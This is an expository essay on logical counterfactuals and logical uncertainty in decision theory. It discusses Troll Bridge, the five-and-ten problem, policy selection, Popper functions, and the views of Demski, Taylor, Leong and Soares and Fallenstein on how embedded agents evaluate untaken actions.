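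Demski nonetheless calls the method a "dirty trick", because the results depend on a good choice of f and he has no rule for choosing it. If f grows too slowly, the agent chooses policies using poor beliefs for a very long time. If it grows too quickly, the agent already knows information it would do better to ignore. In the comments, Richard Ngo suggests using an even earlier market state, f(f(n)), to decide how to use the state at f(n). Martín Soto replies that extra levels give more protection against knowing too much, but make the decision depend more on a state that contains very little information. He thinks no general method can avoid this trade-off, because an agent would take information into account in the process of deciding whether to ignore it.

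In a discussion with Taylor, Demski also raised the more basic difficulty that if an agent ignores the results of its own reasoning, there is no particular reason to expect it to have good beliefs about how source code relates to behaviour. A sensible starting point is not enough, because finding out what a program does takes computation. Policy selection partly answers this, since the early market already reflects some reasoning and reflects more as n grows. That helps in the limit, but an agent acting in round 1,000,000 gets only the reasoning done by day 20.

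Waiting may not help with Troll Bridge either. Demski sketches an argument, which he hadn't checked in detail, that however slowly f grows, the early market will eventually find the Löbian proof and stop selecting policies that cross. Paul Christiano doubted this and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial money wanted to cross. Demski answered that this trader would go broke as soon as the market accepted a proof that crossing is bad, at least if proofs take full effect at once, but he agreed that the argument needed a more thorough check.

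Of all the repairs, policy selection comes closest to needing only logical uncertainty, because it compares policies only by conditioning. But it requires choosing a state of uncertainty to condition in, and different states give different answers. Demski accepts this. He thinks there may be no single correct account of how the world depends on the agent, only a series of accounts from the viewpoints of agents that have done more or less thinking, some of which happen to match our intuitions. If he is right, an agent doesn't need true logical counterfactuals, but its designer still has to choose the viewpoint.

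### Conditional probability without the ratio

The formula P(A and B) / P(A) defines conditional probability in terms of unconditional probabilities. Some philosophers reverse this order. Hájek, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that the ratio is not an adequate analysis of conditional probability. He proves that every assignment of probabilities has "trouble spots", genuine possibilities whose probability is zero, infinitesimal, vague or undefined. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, describes the view that conditional probability is basic and that the ratio formula at best agrees with it and at worst sometimes gets it wrong.

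Leitgeb (2009), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals*, lists axioms for basic conditional probabilities, known as Popper functions. The most important one for an agent is

P(X and Y given Z) = P(X given Z) × P(Y given X and Z).

When Z is certain, the axiom reduces to P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X). If P(X) is above zero, dividing both sides by it gives the ratio formula. If P(X) is zero, the axiom only requires that 0 = 0 × P(Y given X), which is true for any value of P(Y given X). An agent could therefore give "I take the ten" a probability of zero and still be certain of getting $10 given that it takes the ten.

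This helps only if taking the ten is possible. Leitgeb's axioms concern sets of possible worlds, and if A() returns 5, no possible world is one where A() returns 10. The agent would have to condition on the empty set, which I will call E. Another axiom gives E a probability of 1 given E. Since "E and Y" is just E, the axiom above becomes

1 = 1 × P(Y given E),

so every Y has probability 1 given E, which is no more use than the convention in "Logical Induction". To avoid this, the agent would have to count some worlds as possible only because it hadn't yet ruled them out, or use impossible worlds.

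Popper functions don't help with Troll Bridge either. Crossing has a positive probability there, so the ratio formula follows from the axioms, and the agent still values crossing at −10.

Demski therefore proposes rejecting the ratio formula even where it is defined. He starts from a view he attributes to Eisenstat, that counterfactual beliefs may be largely subjective, much as probabilities are in Bayesian theory. People worked out the laws of probability without first finding the one correct set of starting probabilities, and we might similarly look for laws that rational counterfactual beliefs obey without first finding out which counterfactuals are true. Demski's most permissive version requires only that if an agent takes an action, its counterfactual beliefs about that action agree with what actually happens.

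This is enough for the agent to cross the bridge. Suppose its counterfactual expectation is 10 for crossing and 0 for staying, and that arithmetic proves that crossing brings −10. The proof changes the conditional expectation but need not change the counterfactual one, so the agent still crosses and gets 10. The provability of the bad result no longer makes it true, so the Löbian argument fails. Since there is then no such proof, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing can also be 10, and the two expectations differ only in the hypothetical case where the proof exists.

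Demski thinks counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree in every real case, because he can construct a Dutch book against an agent for whom they differ. The permissive version doesn't ensure that they agree. In one version of Newcomb's problem, for example, the closed box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The other box holds $1, and the agent is equally likely to take one box or both. A trader who thinks the contents don't depend on the choice expects $5 from taking one box and $6 from taking both. Another trader, who thinks the prediction will match the choice, expects $10 from taking one box and $1 from taking both.

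The agent takes one box and gets $10, as the second trader predicted. But the traders also bet on what taking both boxes would have brought. The first trader, which has most of the money, now bets on $11. Nobody can test that claim, so the second trader may lose whatever it bet on $1. Demski suspects that the second trader could never profit and that the agent would never learn to prefer one box, though he leaves the question open.

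Called-off bets would solve this problem, because only predictions about the actual choice would count, and the second trader would profit whichever choice the agent made. But a called-off bet made from ordinary shares responds to a proof of "if A, then not B" just as the ratio formula does. Demski wants a new kind of contract that the market doesn't build out of other bets. It would pay if the agent crossed and got 10, and return the stake if the agent stayed. Its price need not collapse when someone proved that crossing brings −10. If crossing never turned out badly, the market could keep treating this case as an exception.

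The troll could adapt by blowing up the bridge whenever an agent crosses because its counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. Demski replies that this troll would punish everyone who doesn't follow evidential decision theory. Agents who do follow it don't cross, so nobody could cross safely, and refusing would no longer look like a mistake.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody has yet shown how to price such contracts. Demski also expects to need the chicken rule, because the market always refunds bets about an action of probability zero, so they give no usable estimate for it. He has claimed that an approach that takes conditional probabilities as basic can handle both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge, but on this account its solution to the first depends partly on the chicken rule. Demski presents the approach as a form of evidential decision theory, but the agent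 needs beliefs about untaken actions that its other probabilities don't determine, which is very close to having a separate rule for supposing.

### A different choice, a different program

Taylor avoids supposing anything impossible by letting the program change with the choice. She imagines a robot that learns its source code is A, takes action X, and later runs A to confirm that it returns X in that situation. A could not have returned Y, but the robot can still say that it could have taken Y if it supposes that its source code would then have been different.

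Taylor answers that the robot has described the alternative wrongly. A policy specifies an action for every possible series of observations, and the same source code can't produce two different policies. If the robot had been disposed to take Y after reading A, it would have had a different policy and therefore different code, say B, and it would have read B. Its action after reading B would depend on the rest of its policy. We therefore have to compare whole policies and give up the assumption that what an agent sees depends only on its earlier actions.

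In Kocurek's terms, Taylor lets "my algorithm" describe whichever program the agent runs. She thinks her view makes the chicken rule unnecessary. A proof that A returns X doesn't stop the robot from evaluating Y, because a robot that took Y would not be running A. Her view also lets one agent judge another's choice afterwards, which is difficult under counterfactual nonrealism.

Demski doubts that this removes the contradictions. If the robot's code had been B, the programmers would have had to write B, which may contradict the facts about how they worked. Taylor accepts that the supposition has consequences for the past. The robot should expect to find that its programmers wrote B, and this difference will ultimately require different initial conditions, laws of physics or random events. She admits that the theory isn't worked out, but thinks it is more promising than a theory of worlds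 that contradict logic.

Demski's main objection is that a consistent world in which the agent acts differently may be very unlike ours. Suppose an agent has faced the same choice many times, and going left has always paid 10 while going right pays 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a version of itself that goes right despite this experience. Programs that do so might exist mostly in strange worlds, where a choice between 10 and 5 is very rare and going right is more likely to pay 100. The agent would then go right and get only 5.

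He extends this to a series of selves. The Nth self goes right whenever it has had at least N turns and has gone right in at most 1/N of them. Suppose one in ten of these selves lives in a world with much higher rewards than ours. By about N = 10, the agent will probably find a self that seems to get much higher rewards. Whenever the agent has gone left more than 90% of the time, imitating that self looks attractive, so the agent goes right until the proportion of left turns falls again. Demski admits that he is "playing fast and loose" with how such an agent would reason, but if he is right, the agent can never learn to go left reliably.

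Taylor replies that logical counterfactuals require something even stranger. If an agent that supposedly maximises U goes right, then going right might maximise U, the agent might be maximising something else, or it might not be a maximiser at all. Holding the agent's code fixed leaves only the first explanation, which Taylor considers the least believable when left is obviously better. An agent that forms a policy of going right on the hundredth turn should expect to discover that it is not a pure maximiser of U.

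This is a good reply to the charge that her suppositions are strange, but it doesn't answer the charge that they lead to bad decisions. A supposition can be a sensible guess about what kind of agent would go right and still be a poor guide to the consequences of going right. Taylor compares the difficulty to Smoking Lesion and expects her view to have a lot in common with evidential decision theory. Demski found the approach more plausible after her explanation, but still expected it to fail in the way he had described.

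A commenter on Taylor's proposal suggests excluding the strange worlds by having the robot imagine a program identical to A except that it returns Y in this one situation, with everything else held fixed. Taylor accepts this as a version of her view that minimizes changes to the code. It would prevent the agent from inferring that it lives in a world of high rewards. But she warns that inserting special cases is a "stupid" way to produce a different choice, which a troll could punish. The smallest change to the code also may not be the one we want. If the predictor contains a copy of A, we have to decide whether to make the same change there. Taylor's view therefore needs a model of how policies, programs and the rest of the world vary together. She acknowledges this when she describes a world model that already specifies what the agent would observe under each policy.

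### Forgetting part of oneself

Another way to avoid the contradiction is to forget the information that produces it, an idea Chris Leong develops in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*. If we know everything about an agent and its environment, only one action is consistent with what we know, so there is nothing left to decide. We therefore erase some information about the agent until several complete and consistent descriptions of the situation fit what we still know, and then choose the best of them.

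In the five-and-ten problem, the agent forgets that it maximises utility. All it remembers about itself is that it takes the five with some probability p and the ten otherwise. Its expected payoff is then

5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p,

which is highest when p is 0. The agent takes the ten without exploring and without having to suppose a contradiction. Leong regards the chicken rule as a trick that lets an agent act as if it had forgotten its own choice without actually forgetting it.

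His main example is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where a perfect predictor puts $1,000,000 in one box only if it predicts that the agent will take just that box after seeing the money. An agent that sees the money can infer that it will take one box, so to restore the choice it has to forget both what it will do and that the box is full. This leaves agents that take one box and get $1,000,000, and agents that take both and get $1,000.

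What to erase is less clear when the agent needs to know something about itself. Leong adds a second choice to the problem. An agent that takes one box then chooses between $1,000 and $2,000, and one that takes both chooses between nothing and $10 million. If the agent forgets that it maximises utility, it no longer knows which offer it will accept, so it can't tell what either first choice is worth. But if it remembers, it may be able to work out its first choice. Leong proposes erasing the information but comparing plans that cover all the choices at once. The best plan is to take both boxes and accept the $10 million.

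How much an agent remembers can also change what its choice appears to affect. In another of Leong's cases, two people will both choose A. The first has learned that the second will choose A, and the second has learned that they will choose alike. Both pieces of information are true, but only the second person has reason to treat the two choices as linked. In the earlier prime number example, the agent has to forget both its output and the correlation between its output and the number in order to prefer Y, but it has to remember the corresponding correlation when it plays against a copy.

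Leong acknowledges that the main difficulty is knowing what to erase, and leaves general methods to future work. A commenter on Taylor's proposal is less worried. To suppose that a broken vase had not been broken, people have to delete some of what they know, and different deletions may give different answers. The commenter thinks this gives a machine's designer freedom, and is a problem only for philosophers looking for the single correct meaning of "if". That is fair if the designer knows in advance which problems the machine will face and what the right answers are, but an agent that meets a new kind of copy or predictor has to choose the deletions itself.

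Forgetting a fact is also not enough if the agent can derive it again. In *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals*, the LessWrong contributor Bunthut tries to prevent this by representing logic as a network. Each point is a sentence, and each line joins two sentences that a single rule of inference turns into each other. A proof is then a path from an axiom to a sentence. If "A() = 10" is true and the agent needs to suppose it is false, removing that one point isn't enough, because another path might lead through "not not A() = 10". Bunthut proposes selecting a set of sentences that every proof of the unwanted truth must pass through, reversing some of them, and blocking the old inferences across that set. The agent then can't recover the truth, however long it reasons.

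Bunthut could not find a rule for choosing the set, and suggests that the right cut may depend on the context as well as on the sentence. The picture does offer an explanation for why logical inductors that have run for only a short time often give sensible answers about untaken actions. Early on, the market may have found the short path from "A() = 5" to "U() = 5" but not the long proof that A() returns something else. Until it finds that proof, it behaves as if someone had made the cut. Policy selection relies on the same delay.

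A coarse self-model might determine where to make the cut without anyone having to specify it. One informal suggestion is that an agent could plan with a simplified model of the world that treats "I take this action", "my code returns this action" and "my programmers don't regard it as a bug" as a single item. Changing that item changes all three, so no contradiction appears. Leong mentions a similar proposal by a contributor called Shminux, in which counterfactuals come from viewing the world at low resolution. Leong's own version removes specific information instead of blurring everything.

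Self-AIXI and the causal version of the agent in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also belong in this group, since both prevent some information about the agent's choice from affecting its beliefs about the world. They can do this cleanly because their designers have already marked which symbols in the history are actions and which are percepts. An agent that finds itself only as a piece of code inside U() has to distinguish its actions from its percepts before it can tell which information to exclude.

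## How the two problems came to be run together

The main texts on the subject list logical uncertainty and logical counterfactuals as two problems, but they are easy to confuse because researchers since 2010 have often described both with the same devices. Exploration, policy selection and forgetting all stop an agent from being too sure of its own output. This can make it seem that the two problems are one, and that the agent was in trouble only because it knew too much.

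### An unknown product in a causal graph

Timeless decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in 2010, puts both ideas into one diagram. It adapts Pearl's causal graphs.

Suppose two calculators in different cities are multiplying 127 by 43. I know how the machines work and which keys their users pressed, but I haven't done the multiplication. If I see a 4 in the hundreds place on one display, I should expect a 4 there on the other. An ordinary causal graph can't represent this connection, because neither display causes the other and they are independent in the graph once I know all their shared physical causes.

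Yudkowsky's remedy is to add a node for the result of the computation, with an arrow to each display. The reasoner doesn't know the product, so it assigns a probability to each of the node's several possible values. In their research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein point out that Bayesian networks, the standard graphs for reasoning about probabilities, assume a logically omniscient reasoner, which would have no use for this node.

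To make a choice, the agent uses a similar node for the output of its own decision algorithm. It sets the node to each option in turn and traces the results wherever the algorithm runs. The node's probabilities express logical uncertainty, but when the agent sets the same node to an option it won't take, it is considering a logical counterfactual.

Being able to reason under logical uncertainty does not enable us to evaluate logical counterfactuals. Suppose two calculators are multiplying 127 by 43, and a graph represents the product as a single node that determines both displays. The product is 5,461, but we set the node to 5,462, so both displays show 5,462. A third calculator is multiplying 127 by 44, which should give 127 more than the first product. We have to decide whether it shows 5,588, the correct answer, or 5,589. Someone who read 5,462 on a display they trusted would infer 5,589.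 But setting the node changes the third display only if the graph connects the two products, and we can't work out whether to connect them just from our uncertainty about the products.

Yudkowsky and Soares later used the term "subjunctive dependence" for the relation between two decision processes that involve the same calculation. Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* explains that this relation can arise through ordinary causes, as when I work out a sum and tell you the answer, and we both act on it. It can also arise without one process causing the other, as when a predictor works out what an agent will choose.

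Soares and Fallenstein credit Yudkowsky (2010) and, independently, Spohn (2012) with the idea of varying the algorithm's output instead of the physical action. They count it as one of the two insights behind updateless decision theory. But they say it is unclear how to represent logical relations in a graph, or how a change to one node should spread to the others. For the opponent that copies A() 80% of the time, they want a graph in which the opponent's move depends on both A() and a source of randomness. Producing that graph is harder than finding all exact copies of A().

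### Separate entries with the same impossible machine

In their 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein discuss logical counterfactuals under decision theory and logical uncertainty under its own heading. They describe a logical counterfactual as one in which a deterministic procedure selects a different action from the one it really selects, and they ask what this would imply for other algorithms. In the section on logical uncertainty, they suggest extending probability theory to "logically impossible" worlds, such as one where a deterministic Rube Goldberg machine does something that it doesn't actually do.

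These descriptions are almost identical, so a reader could easily conclude that a good probability distribution over impossible worlds would solve both problems. Soares and Fallenstein think a theory of logical uncertainty is probably necessary for a theory of counterfactuals, but they don't say it would be sufficient. However, they also write that reasoning about an environment that contains the reasoner is "inherently a problem of reasoning under logical uncertainty", which seems to make logical counterfactuals a part of logical uncertainty.

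In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein reach logical uncertainty from the other direction, starting with an agent that searches for proofs about its options. To handle chance, this agent would have to calculate expected utilities conditional on the logical fact that A() returns a certain policy. Conditioning could bring back the problems of evidential decision theory, including options with probability zero. They conclude that we need to understand the logical effects of a contradictory statement, and add that a better theory of logical uncertainty would plausibly "shed some light" on those effects.

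There was no satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty before 2016. Logical induction filled much of the gap that year, but its inventors were unsure whether it gave good beliefs about counterpossibilities.

### A definition that depends on what the agent can prove

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) separate the problems further. They place logical counterfactuals under decision theory, and logical uncertainty under the problem of building a world-model that fits inside the agent. Under decision theory they also list logical updatelessness, the problem of combining updateless decision theory with logical uncertainty. They warn that these are all parts of one subject and not really separate problems.

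Demski and Garrabrant's short 2019 definition of logical counterfactuals also differs from the one in Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda. The agenda asks about an action that the procedure does not in fact select, while the 2019 definition asks what would happen if you took action B, "given that you can prove that you will instead take action A". An agent that can't yet prove what it will do still faces the problem as the agenda defines it, because it has to evaluate actions that it won't take. Read literally, the 2019 definition doesn't cover this agent, so logical uncertainty appears to solve the problem.

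Demski and Garrabrant clearly don't mean this, since they go on to write that rejecting logical omniscience "doesn't eliminate the issue". The definition is best read as shorthand. Their discussion of predictors gives one reason to think they are right about omniscience. An agent may be unable to work out its own output, but a more powerful predictor can work it out and tell the agent.

Suppose the agent always takes whichever bill, the five or the ten, the predictor says it will take. Either prediction would be accurate, so the predictor can control the agent by choosing which one to announce. The agent also learns its own action without proving anything about its code. An accurate predictor can't do this to an agent that always does the opposite of what it hears, because any prediction it announced would be false. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent can choose its pattern of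 responses to its own advantage. But to do so, it has to compare the outcomes of different patterns, including ones it won't adopt.

### Discarding impossible worlds and keeping them

Both problems involve impossible worlds, but the agent uses them differently. Suppose again that A() returns 10. An agent that doesn't know this treats "A() = 5" as possibly true. Once it has worked out that A() returns 10, it should discard the worlds where A() returns 5, as Soares and Fallenstein recommend for any contradiction it finds.

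To evaluate a logical counterfactual, the agent may need to keep impossible worlds. The reader of const Low who asks what High would have earned has already ruled out every world where const Low returns High. A reasoner that is very good at discarding impossible worlds will have fewer left for answering such questions.

The two problems also require different information about these worlds. The agent needs to know how likely each world is to be the actual one in order to represent its uncertainty, but to evaluate a counterfactual it needs to know which world shows what would have happened. A world that is unlikely to be the actual one can still be the right one to consider when the agent asks about an action it didn't take.

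It is possible to accept one use and reject the other, as Taylor does. She argues against logical counterfactuals, partly because anyone who reasons about an incoherent world for long enough will reach a contradiction. But she accepts that an undecided agent may consider possibilities that are inconsistent in ways it can't detect before it decides. In the agenda, the similarity between the two problems comes from how Soares and Fallenstein describe them, and they don't use it to argue that the problems are the same.

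### Who faces the contradiction?

Commenters on Taylor's 2020 proposal disagreed about whether uncertainty removes the need for logical counterfactuals. One commenter explained why a robot that knows its own code needs them. If the robot will choose X, any world in which it chooses Y is logically incoherent, so the robot has no obvious way to evaluate Y.

A sceptic asked whether such worlds are incoherent from an omniscient point of view or from the robot's own. A typical agent doesn't fully know its decision procedure or that procedure's inputs. As long as the agent treats each option as only a possibility, it doesn't contradict itself, because "possibly X" is compatible with "possibly not X".

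The proponent conceded that Y probably isn't incoherent from the robot's point of view, but argued that agents can still get into trouble. For example, a spurious proof like the one in the five-and-ten problem leads an agent to reject an option without using any information about it, even though that option might be better. The chicken rule blocks such proofs, but the proponent added that Troll Bridge defeats the rule even when the agent has good logical uncertainty. They concluded that a good decision theory needs more than uncertainty about one's action and logical implications about its results.

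The sceptic replied only that they knew of no good reason to think that a perfect decision theory is possible, or that counterfactuals are the main obstacle to one. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the argument. The sceptic made the original point deliberately, and it is correct. It supports the claim that an undecided agent can consider every option, which the four-premise argument depends on, but not the further claim that the agent will value those options correctly.

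The proponent's conclusion is also narrower than it may seem. The spurious proof misleads an agent that relies on logical implications, but the case against an agent that uses conditional probabilities rests on Troll Bridge alone.

### Is omniscience the source of the trouble?

Elsewhere in the same discussion, a commenter argued that counterfactuals are internally consistent and conflict only with what actually happened. We can avoid the conflict by considering them in a "sandbox", separate from our beliefs about the real world. This works for "if it hadn't snowed", because a day without snow is not contradictory.

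Taylor replied that a logical counterfactual is inconsistent in itself. We can deduce from a program's code that it returns X, without having to observe it. If the sandbox contains the code and the ordinary rules of logic, supposing that the program returns Y produces a contradiction inside the sandbox.

The commenter objected that Taylor assumed determinism, perfect knowledge of the code and an obligation to consider hypothetical situations in full detail. Taylor answered that logical counterfactuals are best motivated under exactly these conditions. The commenter is right that a less detailed sandbox could avoid the contradiction. But someone has to choose which details to leave out, and Leong faces the same difficulty when he asks what an agent should forget. Taylor instead proposed letting the code vary with the policy, though she has since written that this works less well than she thought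 in 2020.

Others have treated an agent's uncertainty about her own choice as something she needs. One forum contributor asked whether this has to be indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about who or where one is in the world, and thought that logical uncertainty would be enough. Another wrote that an agent's uncertainty about herself has a "protective effect", but suspected that forced exploration, in which rules make her act unpredictably, gives her only blind randomness instead of the reflective uncertainty she needs about her decision.

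Uncertainty about its own output helps an agent in the five-and-ten problem but not in the prime number example, where the agent already has that uncertainty and conditioning still misleads it. Logical omniscience explains why some conditional probabilities are undefined, but not why relying on a defined one can lead the agent to choose badly.

One researcher sees logical uncertainty as, in a way, probability theory for reasoners with limited resources, which is why a weaker version of the Dutch book argument was so useful there, but doubts that decision theory for embedded agents is expected utility theory for such reasoners. We would expect it to be if the assumption of omniscience were the only problem.

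### A different input or a different output

Dai's explanation of updateless decision theory nearly equates logical counterfactuals with conditional probabilities. Taylor rejects this because, in her view, conditioning on a statement about what some code returns gives only an indicative conditional, like "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did".

Demski disagreed with Taylor about one kind of case. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging the coin lands tails, so the agent gets $10,000 only if Omega predicts that it would have paid on heads. The statement "The program returns 'pay' when its input is 'heads'" can be true or false even though the coin landed tails. Demski therefore thought that treating the agent as a function of its observations already assumed that there are facts about what it would have done. Taylor answered that when the observation is a sensory input, what the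 program returns for that input is an ordinary logical fact, not a logical counterfactual. Demski accepted the clarification.

A simpler program shows the difference. Let f take a number and return its square. Even if nobody ever runs f on 7, we can work out that it would return 49. Someone who hasn't done the multiplication is logically uncertain about the answer, but doesn't have to suppose anything impossible. The question of what would follow if f returned 50 for the input 7 is about a logical counterfactual.

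Another commenter on Taylor's proposal used the term "logical counterfactual" differently. They wrote that people calculate logical counterfactuals all the time, because we can read a program's code and work out what it would do with an input it has never received. The claim is correct in this sense of the term, but it makes the original problem seem already solved. An agent like A() has to consider a different output for the same input, and working out what a program does with other inputs doesn't help with that.

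*Counterfactuals, thick and thin* describes more precisely what conditional probabilities leave out. To construct a thin counterfactual, we write the outcome as a function of the action and another variable, Z, that is independent of the action. We then hold Z fixed and change the action. There are often several ways to do this. In the earlier example of the guess and the coin, Z could be either how the coin landed or whether it differed from the guess. A thick concept of counterfactuals, such as Pearl's, treats some of these ways as better than others.

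Before the agent learns anything about the outcome, every thin counterfactual gives the same expected utilities as conditioning, because the probabilities for Z don't depend on the action. Thin counterfactuals can differ only afterwards, on what would have happened in a particular case. When the action and the outcome have no common cause, a defender of conditioning could fairly reply that an agent needs advice before it acts and can do without hindsight. But in the prime number example, every thin counterfactual for the action and the number gives the same bad advice as conditioning, so the agent needs something thicker before it chooses. According to the post, nobody had yet formalised a thick concept for logical uncertainty.

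### Where the problems do meet

An agent needs probabilities for logical statements if it compares its options by conditioning on its code's output, as in Dai's version of updateless decision theory. The alternative is to make "I" a basic element of the agent's picture of the world, which Dai expected to cause all kinds of problems.

An agent that uses logical counterfactuals also needs such probabilities, because a supposition may have consequences that take too long to work out. Suppose we had a perfect rule for deciding what else changes when A() returns 5, and that under this rule a copy of A() would also return 5. The copy's output might be the input to another program that runs for a billion steps before it determines the payoff. The agent would have to guess the payoff even though it knew exactly what to suppose. An account of counterfactuals that worked only for a logically omniscient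 reasoner would therefore be useless to an embedded agent.

Both problems also arise when an agent has to decide how to use what it has worked out. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game of Slepnev's in which a human and a powerful agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the amount they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is a very good predictor, so the human writes 9, reasoning that the agent will foresee this and settle for 1. The agent simulates the human, predicts the 9 and writes 1.

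The agent does worse than the human because it can predict more. If it treats the 9 as settled, its best reply is 1, since any higher number gets it nothing. But the human wrote 9 only because they expected the agent to give way. To see any advantage in insisting on 5, the agent has to consider what the human would have written if agents with its algorithm did not give way. This is a question about logical counterfactuals. The agent also has to decide whether to choose its policy before or after simulating the human, which is the problem of logical updatelessness.

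Taylor's proposal treats logical facts and observations differently. Her agent takes account of whatever it has deduced, but chooses its policy as if it had not yet made its observations. Demski liked this because nobody had found a way to treat the two kinds of uncertainty alike, except by taking account of everything the agent learns. But it still seemed wrong to him that they should be so different.
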